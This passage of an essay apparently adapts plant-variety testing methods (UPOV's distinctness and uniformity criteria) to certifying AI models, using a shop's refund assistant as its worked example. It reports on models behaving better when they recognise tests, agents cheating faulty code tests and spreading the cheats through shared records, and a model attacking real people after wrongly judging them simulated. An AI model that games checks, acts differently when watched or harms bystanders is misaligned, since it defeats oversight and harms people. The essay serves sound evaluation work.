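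To check that the interaction isn't noise, the shop can compare the last two gaps, which differ by 8 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 1.1 points for the gap in short Polish conversations and 1.7 for the gap in long ones. For the difference between the gaps, it is √(1.1² + 1.7²), or about 2.0 points. The 8-point difference is four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single gap takes twice as many trials in each condition, because an interaction combines the noise from four rates instead of two, assuming all four are equally noisy.

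Some interactions appear on one scale but not another. If long conversations doubled both models' rates, from 2 to 4 per cent and from 4 to 8, the gap in percentage points would double but the ratio would stay the same. The shop loses money on each refund, so percentage points suit it better. In the table the models swap ranks, which is an interaction on either scale.

A single rate describes model B fairly well. A certificate for model A would have to report long Polish conversations separately or exclude them. Excluding them is honest only if the shop sends those customers to a member of staff.

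### Blind judges

If there is a dispute about whether a candidate variety differs from an existing one, the office can hold a blind trial. It presents plants of both varieties in a random order that only the tester knows, and a judge, sometimes the breeder, says which variety each plant belongs to. UPOV suggests unequal numbers, such as 51 plants of the candidate and 69 of the other, presumably so that the judge can't work out the last plants by counting. A judge who guessed at random would get 70 or more of the 120 right about 4 per cent of the time.

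People who score AI answers need the same protection. An examiner who knows an answer came from the new version may score it more kindly or more harshly. The test centre should therefore remove names and dates from the two models' answers, shuffle the answers together, and use unequal numbers from each model. A judge model should get the same shuffled, unlabelled answers.

### When the model recognises a test

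A plant trial only has to blind the people, but an AI trial would ideally blind the model too, which is becoming difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

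Other measurements are lower, partly because they measure something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an Anthropic figure of about 29 per cent for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, across a whole set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also uses a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It did in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The rise from 36 to 43 per cent is meaningful because both figures use the same measure, but comparing 43 with 96 per cent means very little.

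Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding task that offered an obvious chance to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls this work, which took a couple of days and covered one task, very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a similar pattern from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

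On the other side, Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Kaplan's own questions looked like tests, and those that looked most like tests gave similar results to the rest. The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that the effect varies by model and may be growing in the newest ones. The 43 per cent figure doesn't settle the matter because, as cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how far the choices moved or in which direction.

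A model that takes a situation for a test may also behave worse than it otherwise would. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the situation was replicated in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

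For the refund assistant, the size of the error is easy to calculate once the rates are known. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant approves 1 per cent of forbidden refunds when it takes a request to be a test and 4 per cent when it doesn't. Suppose also that it recognises 60 per cent of test requests and mistakes 5 per cent of real requests for tests.

Rate in the trial: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 4% = 2.2%

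Rate in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%

Running more trials would only estimate the 2.2 per cent more precisely. The shop also can't find the two underlying rates by sorting its test answers by whether the model mentioned a test, because the requests that look like tests may also be the easy ones. It would have to vary the cue itself, as peralice did, by adding a line about testing to a random half of the requests. Even then, the assistant may already treat requests in the other half as tests, so the comparison could understate the effect.

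### Replies to evaluation awareness

One response is to make the tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also finds its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. It advises software developers to use realistic data and tool responses because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For the shop, that means order numbers in the right format and delivery dates that match the carrier's records. Realism is worth the effort, but the next model may detect a test that last year's model did not.

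Another is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter test awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A test centre could do this with the developer's help, but the shop could not, because it only buys answers.

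Sampling real use seems the best solution for the refund assistant, since a real request contains no test to detect. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control of advanced models should shift from relying mainly on tests before release to relying mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring. The shop could route 10 per cent of its refund requests to a new assistant and check the order log. At the earlier invented figure of 200,000 forbidden requests a year, the new assistant would receive about 55 of them a day, so a 650-trial test would take 12 days. If the assistant had a 4 per cent error rate, the test would cost the shop about 26 refunds.

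This is acceptable for refunds but not for disclosing customers' addresses. For serious harms, tests before release are still necessary, and examiners can weigh bad and clean results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the setting was simulated. A clean result deserves less weight if the model recognised the test.

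### Instances that influence one another

The binomial calculations for off-types assume that one trial doesn't affect another. In a field, tall varieties can shade short ones, so examiners plant border rows around a plot and leave them out of the observations, or group varieties of similar height. Windblown pollen interferes in a different way, by changing the genes of the next generation, so rye growers keep their seed fields well away from other varieties.

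Instances of a model can affect one another if they share a memory or a record of work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the code tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept failing this test, or point out the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to get past the faulty test. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 submissions.

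Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each could open a file listing the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents cheated, or 33 per cent, although the file was still empty and they had nothing to imitate. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence that only the teams had received, which told them that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Anyone who compared teams with lone agents and overlooked the sentence would have wrongly attributed the increase to teamwork.

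Imitation also had a large effect. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), 94 per cent of agents in one team experiment cheated after seeing a colleague's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, 59 of 172 agents cheated even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over successive rounds after a single planted violation, though warnings from honest agents limited the spread. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

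In most of these experiments, researchers introduced the first cheat, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Agents can also start cheating on their own. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one of 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures found a way to exploit the grader. The trick spread in 27 minutes, and 14 per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, while about a quarter reported the cheating.

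*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports the opposite result. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied or removed the cheat. This puts the copying rate below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that product and set-up. Mawer argues that agents pick up cheating from the rules for accepting work and not from the code around them, which fits Vaid's finding about the one sentence. The strong resistance of Opus 5.5 suggests that the choice of model may also have mattered.

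A shared record interferes with agents in both of the ways that neighbouring plants interfere with each other in the field. Like shade, it changes the behaviour of agents already at work, and like pollen, it passes the change on to agents that start later. Unlike pollen, it doesn't change what is inherited, which for an agent is its weights. Clearing the record therefore lets the next agent start with the same weights and without the earlier agents' influence.

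The refund assistant therefore needs two trials. In the first, every instance has its own empty memory, so each conversation counts separately. In the second, the instances share memory as they will in use, so each group counts as one unit. Fifty instances with one shared memory could all follow the same bad note, so they may provide little more evidence than one instance. Ten groups of five, each with its own shared memory, would provide ten independent results. Running only the first trial would be a mistake if the shop intends to connect the instances, because the assistant would be certified under a condition that never occurs in use.

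### How far a result carries

A variety description is useful to a farmer because the variety's genes act in much the same way in the farmer's field as in the test plot. The good behaviour a model learns in training may not carry over to new settings as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

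This is especially a problem for a certificate if the test resembles the training. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training with chat-style questions made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. peralice saw something similar with Fable 5.2, which hardly ever cheated in most environments of a benchmark built to tempt it, but cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method.

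UPOV has a statistical rule that uses several years of data to judge distinctness. UPOV notes that the rule was tested on different years but not on different locations, so an office that wants to replace a second year with a second location has to check that the rule's assumptions still apply.

The shop can make a similar check with its factorial trial, by using some conditions to predict another. Model B's rate of forbidden approvals was 4 per cent in short English conversations. Making the conversations long added 1 percentage point, and switching them to Polish instead added nothing. Together, these effects predict a rate of 5 per cent for long Polish conversations, which is what the trial found. For model A, the same calculation predicts 3 per cent, but the trial found 11 per cent. The shop would therefore have some grounds for extending model B's result to a mixture of conditions it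 hadn't tested, but no grounds for doing so with model A's.

Even for model B, two languages are too few to support a claim about languages in general. The shop should either test each language it serves or list the tested ones on the certificate. It should also ask the developer what the training covered, and reserve conditions that differ from it for the trial. If the developer used short English chat messages to teach the assistant to refuse late refunds, the most informative test would be a long email thread in another language, with the delivery date given three messages earlier.

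## Distinctness: telling one model from another

The shop can rely on a trial result only if the assistant it buys is the one the examiners tested. Plant variety trials test distinctness for a related reason, to establish exactly what the breeder owns. Two breeders can't both hold an exclusive right over the same wheat, so the examiners have to distinguish the new variety from every other. UPOV's *Examining Distinctness* (2015) points out that the office must declare a right void if the variety turns out not to have been distinct when the office granted it.

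An AI certificate gives nobody an exclusive right, so distinctness would instead help customers check that the system in use is the tested one and not a cheaper substitute, and tell when a new version differs enough from the last to count as new. A customer who only buys answers can't check a hash of the weights, and needs evidence from the model's behaviour.

### Consistent and clear differences

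The convention doesn't define "clearly distinguishable". UPOV interprets it to mean that the difference between two varieties must be consistent and clear. Examiners usually check for consistency over two independent growing cycles.

What counts as a clear difference depends on the type of characteristic. For a qualitative characteristic, two different states are enough. If one assistant can accept a photograph of damaged goods and another can't, they are distinct.

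Examiners score some quantitative characteristics in steps, such as 1 to 9, and a clear difference is often two steps. A one-step difference can mislead because a variety at the top of step 6 may be almost identical to one at the bottom of step 7. Similarly, if the shop sorted rates of forbidden approvals into bands two percentage points wide, assistants with rates of 3.9 and 4.1 per cent would fall into different bands. Examiners can accept a smaller difference when they grow two similar varieties side by side, which UPOV considers the most reliable comparison.

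Counting steps doesn't work for pseudo-qualitative characteristics, such as the assistant's way of refusing, because the numbers are little more than labels. Examiners would have to compare the actual answers.

Under UPOV's rules, a difference in uniformity alone doesn't make a variety distinct. Suppose every instance of the old assistant approves 2 per cent of forbidden refunds, while instances of the new one approve between 0 and 6 per cent, with an average of 2. Under the plant rule, the new assistant isn't distinct from the old one, though it may well fail the uniformity test.

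### The reference collection

A candidate must differ from every variety of "common knowledge". A variety can enter common knowledge when somebody in any country sells it, publishes a detailed description of it, or keeps living plants of it in a public collection. UPOV's *Constitution and Maintenance of Variety Collections* (2008) tells offices to list these varieties, build a collection of the relevant ones, and choose varieties from that collection to grow beside each candidate. The collection contains written descriptions and, where necessary, seed or living plants. It should include varieties that have dropped off the official lists.

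Examiners could not grow every possible pair of varieties. In a French example in UPOV's *Guidance on the Use of Biochemical and Molecular Markers* (2020), the collection has about 3,000 parent lines of maize and 350 new ones need testing, which makes more than a million pairs. Besides grouping varieties by single traits such as ear colour, examiners can leave out pairs that differ widely overall. French software called GAIA adds up the differences between two varieties, giving more weight to large differences in reliable characteristics and ignoring any below a minimum size.

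An AI test centre would need a similar shortcut, since Laufer and colleagues found 1.86 million models on a single website. It could start by excluding models that can't use an order-lookup tool. It could also ask the developer to name the most similar models it knows of, as UPOV's questionnaire asks breeders to name similar varieties.

### When a provider retires a model

Under the UK's white clover protocol (2026), the test centre requests new seed from a variety's maintainer when its stock in cold storage falls below 100 grams or shows signs of deterioration. It then grows the old and new seed for up to two seasons to check that they match. If the new seed fails, the maintainer can send another sample, and if that fails too, the centre deletes the variety from the collection.

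A file of weights doesn't deteriorate, and a hash can authenticate a new copy in minutes. But the provider of a closed model may hold the only copies and can withdraw the model at any time. Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 in a well-known comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the research on them. They suggest that providers let users choose an exact version and commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period. They knew of no provider that did this with assurances users could trust.

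Ideally, the developer would deposit the model's weights and serving software with the test centre, under seal, as a condition of certification. Developers may refuse, because a leak could cost them far more than a breeder would lose if someone stole a two-kilogram wheat sample. In that case, the centre should at least keep every answer from the original trial. A new judge model could score those answers again, but the centre could not ask the retired model new questions.

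Plant offices have the same difficulty when they can't obtain living material. UPOV lets them publish the candidate's description and invite objections, or consult a panel of experts, but only if the examination as a whole remains effective.

Old results can also fill some of the gap. The white clover centre sows its reference varieties in two years out of every three and uses data from earlier years to estimate the missing results. In an invented example, a retired model wrongly approved 3 per cent of forbidden refunds in 2025, when ten other models averaged 5 per cent. If the same ten average 7 per cent on the 2026 requests, the retired model would probably have scored about 5 per cent on them. This estimate assumes that the new requests raise every model's error rate by the same amount. Clover examiners can check their estimates when they next sow the variety, but this check isn't possible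 for a retired model.

### How large a difference must be

For measured characteristics, UPOV has the combined-over-years distinctness criterion (COYD). It compares two varieties' averages over two or three years and sets the smallest gap that counts as a difference. That minimum depends on how much the differences between varieties vary from year to year.

Suppose a test centre measures the rate of forbidden approvals for 11 models on three occasions, with new requests each time. Harder requests that raise every model's rate equally don't affect the comparison, because the gaps between models stay the same. The criterion therefore removes each model's average and each occasion's average, and measures the remaining variation.

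For example, one model averages 5 per cent over the three occasions. On the third occasion, the average for all the models is 2 points higher than usual, so this model would be expected to score 7 per cent. If it scores 10 per cent, the leftover is 3 points. The centre squares the leftovers for all 33 results, adds them up, and divides by the degrees of freedom to get the varieties-by-years mean square. The degrees of freedom are the number of leftovers that can vary independently, which for 11 models and three occasions is (11 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 20. In this invented case the mean square is 4 squared percentage points, so a typical leftover is about 2 points.

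Averaging over several occasions divides this variance by the number of occasions. The gap between two models contains the errors of both averages, so its variance is twice as large. Taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap, and multiplying by t gives the least significant difference (LSD), the smallest gap that counts:

LSD = t × √2 × √(varieties-by-years mean square ÷ number of years)

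The value of t comes from a standard table and depends on the degrees of freedom and the risk of error. With 20 degrees of freedom, it is 2.086 at the 5 per cent level and 2.845 at the 1 per cent level.

At 5 per cent: 2.086 × √2 × √(4 ÷ 3) = 3.4 percentage points

At 1 per cent: 2.845 × √2 × √(4 ÷ 3) = 4.6 percentage points

If the refund assistant averages 2 per cent, a model that averages 5 per cent isn't distinct from it on this behaviour. A model that averages 6 per cent is distinct only at the 5 per cent significance level, and one that averages 7 per cent is distinct at both levels. At the 5 per cent level, two models with the same underlying rate would appear distinct in about 5 per cent of comparisons.

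UPOV's example uses the number of days that 14 ryegrass varieties took to come into ear. The mean square over three years is 2.54, so two varieties must differ by at least 3.6 days to count as distinct at the 1 per cent level. One candidate averages 52 days and is distinct from all the others. Another averages 73 days, within three days of five established varieties, so it would have to differ from those five in some other characteristic.

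### Why unsteady behaviour needs a larger gap

If the models' rates varied more from one occasion to the next, a gap between two averages would be more likely to come from the particular requests in the trial. A mean square of 16 instead of 4 would double the minimum gap at the 5 per cent level to 6.8 points. A trial can therefore separate two models on a small difference in a steady behaviour and still fail to separate them on a larger difference in an erratic one.

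Sending more requests on each occasion reduces the minimum gap only slightly. If each rate is near 5 per cent and comes from 500 independent requests, random sampling contributes about 1 of the 4 squared percentage points of variance, so even unlimited requests would lower the gap only from 3.4 to 3.0 percentage points. To reduce it much further, the centre needs more occasions. This property of COYD is useful because, with a simple significance test and enough requests, almost any two models would differ significantly on almost anything.

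The centre can also use the criterion to calculate how much accuracy it loses when it compares a new model with a retired one through old results. The standard error of a direct comparison on a single occasion is √(2 × 4), or 2.8 points. If the centre links two occasions through ten models tested on both, the standard error rises to √(2 × 4 + 2 × 4 ÷ 10), or 3.0 points. The loss is small as long as the retired model would have been no more erratic on the new requests than the other models.

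COYD has some weaknesses that matter for AI. It uses one mean square for every model, but a rate near zero usually varies less than a rate near 50 per cent. UPOV also recommends at least 10 degrees of freedom and preferably 20, so a centre with only three or four reference models would need results from earlier trials too. In some years the differences between varieties shrink, as when a late spring makes grasses come into ear at nearly the same time. Very easy requests would similarly shrink the differences between models. UPOV's remedy is to estimate how much each year stretches or compresses the differences, and adjust for it.

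A single unusual occasion can also make two models look distinct when they are not. Suppose the gaps between two models are 0, 1 and 14 points. The average is 5, which exceeds the 1 per cent limit, but nearly all of it comes from the third occasion. UPOV checks for this by dividing the mean square for that pair by the overall mean square. Here these are 30.5 and 4, which gives a ratio of 7.6. A ratio above 5.8 would occur by chance only 1 per cent of the time, so the centre should look for an explanation before it calls the models distinct.

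Comparing more characteristics also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Under the white clover protocol, two varieties are distinct if they differ at the 1 per cent level in at least one characteristic. If a centre used that level to compare two identical models on 20 independent behaviours, it would find at least one false difference 18 per cent of the time, and far more often at the 5 per cent level. It should choose a few behaviours in advance and use the stricter level. The clover examiners use derived characteristics, such as the ratio of leaf length to width, only if the basic measurements don't separate two varieties. The candidate must then be uniform in the derived characteristic too. An AI test centre could copy this rule.

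### Identifying a model from its answers or weights

Two different models may have the same rate of forbidden approvals. Examiners can identify a model by anything typical of it, however trivial, which is called fingerprinting. A related task, provenance testing, is to check whether one model descends from another.

One kind of fingerprint uses questions that have many acceptable answers and that different models answer differently. Parikh's request to name a tree would not work well, because it nearly always produced "oak". Suppose model A gives its most common answer to a question 90 per cent of the time, and model B gives that same answer 70 per cent of the time (invented rates). An examiner asks an unknown model the question 50 times, each in a new conversation, and identifies it as A if it gives that answer at least 41 times. By the binomial formula, this test wrongly rejects A 2.5 per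 cent of the time and wrongly accepts B 4 per cent of the time.

With five such questions, the examiner can pool 250 answers and allow up to 45 that differ. Both error rates then fall below 1 in 10,000, but only for models that differ from A as much as B does. A new version of A might give the same answers as A to all five questions, and then no number of repeats would separate them. The shop's instructions to discuss only refunds could also change the answers, so the centre has to record the fingerprint in the certified set-up.

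The method in *DiFR* for detecting compression is far more sensitive, but it needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. The developer can instead train the model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase. If the reply is a string of eight random digits, an unrelated model guessing at random would produce it once in 100 million tries. But later fine-tuning may erase the secret reply, so a missing reply is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Anyone who learns the reply can also train another model to give it.

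Examiners who have both models' weights can compare them directly. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and often changes them only slightly, so the two sets remain strongly correlated. Two models that started from different random weights should show almost no correlation. For a million independent pairs of weights, the correlation would typically be within about 0.001 of zero, so a value of 0.05 would be very hard to explain by chance. A developer who wants to hide a model's ancestry can reorder its internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs. The examiner would then have to match up the units before comparing the weights.

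These calculations show what the tests could do under simple assumptions. Before relying on a test, the centre should try it on models whose ancestry it knows. As with forbidden approvals, it would need 299 clean results, here from independent pairs of unrelated models, to put the false-match rate below 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent rate may be too high for searching a large collection, because it would produce about ten false matches among 1,000 unrelated models. The centre would also need a separate trial with known descendants to find out how many the test misses.

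### What UPOV allows DNA markers to show

Plant offices face a similar problem. A DNA marker is a detectable difference at a particular place in the genome. A laboratory can test for one without waiting for a harvest, but UPOV hasn't let markers replace the field trial.

UPOV's *Possible Use of Molecular Markers in the Examination of Distinctness* (2011) describes a 2002 review of proposals to treat marker differences in rose and wheat as grounds for distinctness. The reviewers reached no consensus. One concern was that examiners could keep adding markers without limit until they found a difference, and another was that the difference might not be visible in the plant. For example, a marker test could easily have separated the two Williams 82 soybean plants.

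The same objection applies to AI models. A new hash or an altered fingerprint shows that something has changed, but a customer also wants to know whether the change affects refunds.

UPOV accepts markers for two narrower purposes. Examiners can use a marker in place of a field characteristic if they have verified the link between the two and test as many plants as they would in the field. In tomatoes, for example, one marker detects forms of a gene that make the plant resistant to a mosaic virus. A different gene can provide the same resistance, but it has no reliable marker. A positive result therefore confirms resistance, but if the result is negative, examiners must expose the plants to the virus to find out whether they are resistant.

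Engineers might similarly find an internal signal that appears when the refund assistant approves forbidden refunds. If the signal proved reliable, it could save some testing. But its absence wouldn't rule out forbidden approvals in a new version, which might produce them through a different internal process.

Markers can also help examiners choose which varieties to grow side by side. In the French maize study, experts judged 504 pairs in the field, and researchers compared the same pairs using 60 markers. The experts rated no pair with a genetic distance above 0.15 as similar or very close. Examiners can therefore skip the field comparison for pairs with a distance of at least 0.2, as long as their visible characteristics also differ moderately. AI fingerprints seem suited to the same job. They can identify a model's nearest relatives, and the behavioural trial can then test whether the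 differences are clear.

UPOV's *Molecular Techniques* (2025) presents draft guidance on validating markers. If a marker doesn't confirm the breeder's claim, a field trial or a biological test follows. Some markers may be trade secrets, and breeders worry that DNA data could reveal the sources of their breeding material. AI developers have the same reasons to keep weights and training data private.

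### Fine-tuned and distilled models

A fine-tuned model may be the counterpart of an essentially derived variety, and comparing weights can provide evidence of its descent. It is harder to decide how much a model must change before it no longer counts as derived from the original. Plant offices face this question too, and UPOV's 2025 document lists work on thresholds for soybeans.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's answers. The new model, often a smaller one, may start from random weights and inherit none from the original. It resembles a wheat bred from unrelated parents to look like a rival's variety. Under the plant rules, that wheat isn't essentially derived from the rival's variety, because it doesn't keep the rival's genes. But the rival's right still covers it if examiners can't clearly distinguish the two.

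Comparing weights and comparing answers can therefore give opposite results. A heavily fine-tuned model may have nearly the same weights as its parent but behave quite differently. A distilled model may give answers very similar to its parent's, at least to the sort of requests it learned from, even though their weights are unrelated. Similar answers alone can't show which process produced the model, and two developers who trained on the same public text might also get similar answers without copying each other.

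A certificate should name the model that supplied the starting weights and any models whose answers went into the training data. The developer would have to declare the latter, since examiners may be unable to detect them. The new model should not inherit a certificate from either kind of parent. If a shop replaced its assistant with a cheaper distilled copy, the copy might handle ordinary returns perfectly but approve more refunds than the original when customers tell sad stories, because its training data contained few such stories.

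### Whether distinctness matters for safety

Someone concerned mainly with safety could object that testing for distinctness is misplaced effort. Two models that never reveal a customer's address are both safe in that respect even if they are indistinguishable, and a highly distinctive model may reveal addresses every day. A distinctness requirement could also reward pointless quirks, such as opening every reply with an unusual greeting.

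The objection seems right about one part of the plant rule. There is no good safety reason to refuse a model a certificate because it behaves like an existing one. An AI test centre could drop the requirement that a candidate differ from every known model, and so avoid most of the work of maintaining a reference collection.

A model's identity and ancestry still matter. If a provider substitutes another model, the shop has safety results for a system it isn't using. If researchers discover that a widely used model reveals addresses when a message contains a certain phrase, the shop needs to know whether its assistant descends from that model. Descent would be a good reason to test the assistant for the fault that day, though it wouldn't prove that the assistant has it.

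Ancestry also affects how much protection a second model provides. Suppose the shop has another model review every approval, and each model misses 2 per cent of forbidden refunds (an invented rate). If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 4 forbidden refunds in 10,000. If they inherited the same blind spot from a common parent, they could both miss the same 200. Unrelated weights don't guarantee independent mistakes, since the two models may have learned from similar data. The shop should choose a reviewer with different ancestry, then test both models on the same requests and count how often both fail.

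## Uniformity: checking that deployed copies behave alike

UPOV describes a striped pelargonium whose flowers differ on the same plant. The variety is still uniform if every plant carries the same mixture. An examiner who picked one flower from each of two plants would probably see a difference, but would learn very little about the plants.

The refund assistant's deployed instances are like the plants, with answers as their flowers. Random sampling makes an instance's answers vary, so the test of uniformity is whether the instances approve forbidden refunds at the same rate.

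### Variation within and between instances

Suppose the shop sends the same 500 forbidden requests to each of its 50 instances, and every instance has a true approval rate of 2 per cent (all figures in this example are invented). The instances would approve 10 requests on average, with a binomial standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1. An instance with 6 approvals and one with 15 could therefore be working identically.

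To test whether the instances differ by more than chance, the shop can compare the variance of the 50 counts with the 9.8 that the formula gives for chance alone (the square of 3.1). If the variance is 20, dividing it by 9.8 and multiplying by 49, the number of instances minus one, gives 100. For identical instances, this figure would exceed 66 only 5 per cent of the time, so these instances probably do differ. Subtracting the chance variance from the total leaves 10.2, and its square root is 3.2 approvals in 500, so the instances' true approval rates typically lie about 0.6 percentage points from the average.

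The binomial prediction can overstate the variance between healthy instances when every instance gets the same requests. In an extreme case, ten of the requests always win approval and the other 490 never do. Every healthy instance would then score exactly 10, and a score of 13 would be suspicious. The shop solves this problem with a null test, running the battery several times on one instance and using the variance of those counts in place of 9.8.

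### A limit taken from comparable varieties

The shop still has to decide how much variation between instances to accept, and for traits such as reply length there is no obvious figure. UPOV has the same problem with cross-pollinated crops such as rye, so it uses a relative limit. A candidate must not be significantly less uniform than varieties of the same type that examiners have already tested and found uniform enough.

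For traits that examiners measure plant by plant, UPOV has the combined-over-years uniformity criterion (COYU), a companion to the distinctness criterion COYD. It has six steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the plants within each plot, and average the plots of each variety for each year.
2. Add 1 to each result and take the natural logarithm, which makes the figures easier to analyse.
3. Estimate how this figure depends on the variety's average. In some species, varieties with larger plants vary more in size, so a single limit would be too strict for them and too lenient for small ones.
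4. Subtract the expected figure from the actual one, and add back the overall average.
5. Average each variety's adjusted figures over the years.
6. Fail the candidate if its result is above this limit:

limit = average for comparable varieties + t × √(V × (1/k + 1/(Rk)))

Here k is the number of years and R the number of comparable varieties. V is the variance of their adjusted figures after removing differences between years, and t depends on the risk of error that the office accepts. UPOV recommends at least 20 degrees of freedom, which takes 11 comparable varieties over two years or eight over three.

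An AI test centre could apply the criterion to reply length, treating each instance's average length as the height of one plant. Suppose it tests 11 comparable services on two occasions. Their adjusted figures average 1.50, with a variance of 0.04 (also invented). At the 1 per cent level, t is 2.53 and the limit is 1.50 + 2.53 × √(0.04 × (1/2 + 1/22)), or 1.87. Reversing the logarithm turns 1.50 into a standard deviation of 3.5 words between instances, and 1.87 into 5.5. A candidate service passes if the standard deviation of its instances' average reply lengths is no more than about 5.5 words.

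### The change to splines

The third step is changing. In UPOV's current guidance, the examiner sorts the comparable varieties by their averages and takes a moving average, so a variety's expected figure is the mean of its own figure and those of the four varieties on each side of it. The new version fits a smooth curve, called a spline, through all the points. Work on this change began in 2008, according to *COYU Development Update 2025* (Roberts, Nutter and colleagues, 2025).

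The moving-average and spline versions of the criterion usually agree. UPOV's *The Combined-Over-Years Uniformity Criterion (COYU)* (2022) describes a British comparison on past data for ryegrass, peas, onions, swedes and oilseed rape, in which few decisions changed, all of them marginal. The two versions can disagree badly when a candidate's average lies outside the range of the comparable varieties. The moving average then extends the trend as a flat line, while the spline continues its slope and allows for more uncertainty the further out it goes. In one illustration, the same candidate varies less than expected under the moving average and considerably more than expected under the spline.

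In an earlier study, this situation arose in about 13 per cent of perennial ryegrass cases but only 1 to 2 per cent of oilseed rape cases. The British experts argue that nobody should automatically accept either method's result in such cases, and that a crop expert should review them. According to UPOV's *Report* (2026), the UK was running the two versions in parallel in June 2026 to compare them, so the change was still under way.

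The same caution applies to an assistant whose replies are twice as long as those of any comparable service. A formula will still produce a limit, but there is no evidence about how much variation is normal at that length. The test centre should find services with longer replies to compare it with, or set a limit on other grounds.

### When a relative limit suits AI

A relative limit works well when variation in a behaviour does little harm and nobody knows how uniform the behaviour can be made. Examples include reply length and how often the assistant suggests an exchange. The limit tightens automatically as the comparable services become more uniform.

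A limit based on comparable services is a bad choice for forbidden approvals. If every comparable service had a few instances that approved 10 per cent of forbidden refunds, a candidate with the same fault would pass, and the shop would still lose money. When the shop knows what a behaviour costs, it should set the limit itself.

### Why identical copies give different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same request even when operators switch off random sampling. They do this by setting the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each choice, to zero. The model should then always choose the most likely next piece of text, or token, and so give the same answer. *DiFR* cites a September 2025 article by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who put one request through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

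Identical copies of a model can answer the same prompt differently, mainly because of rounding, which depends partly on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). A customer could therefore get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

Mixture-of-experts models have a further cause of variation. They send each token to a few of their many specialised parts, and each part has limited capacity, so which parts process one customer's text can depend on what other customers have sent.

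He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that software can remove much of this variation by doing the calculation the same way at every batch size. The method works for one type of chip running one version of the software, but it doesn't make different chips give the same results.

If all 50 instances have this noise to the same degree, it does not make them less uniform, just as striped petals do not make a variety less uniform when every plant has them. The instances could differ if one region is always busier or has different chips, and if the resulting rounding favours approval. There is no particular reason to expect rounding to favour approval, but checking takes little extra work if the trial already covers every region and chip.

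### Comparing a service with reference weights

A difference in wording may show that two copies are running different models or software, even when their refund rates look the same. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops one for customers who can see only a service's answers.

The customer first chooses some requests and collects several answers to each from the service and from a trusted reference. The reference can be a copy of published weights, or the same service at an earlier date. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same request and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The final figure is:

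difference = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

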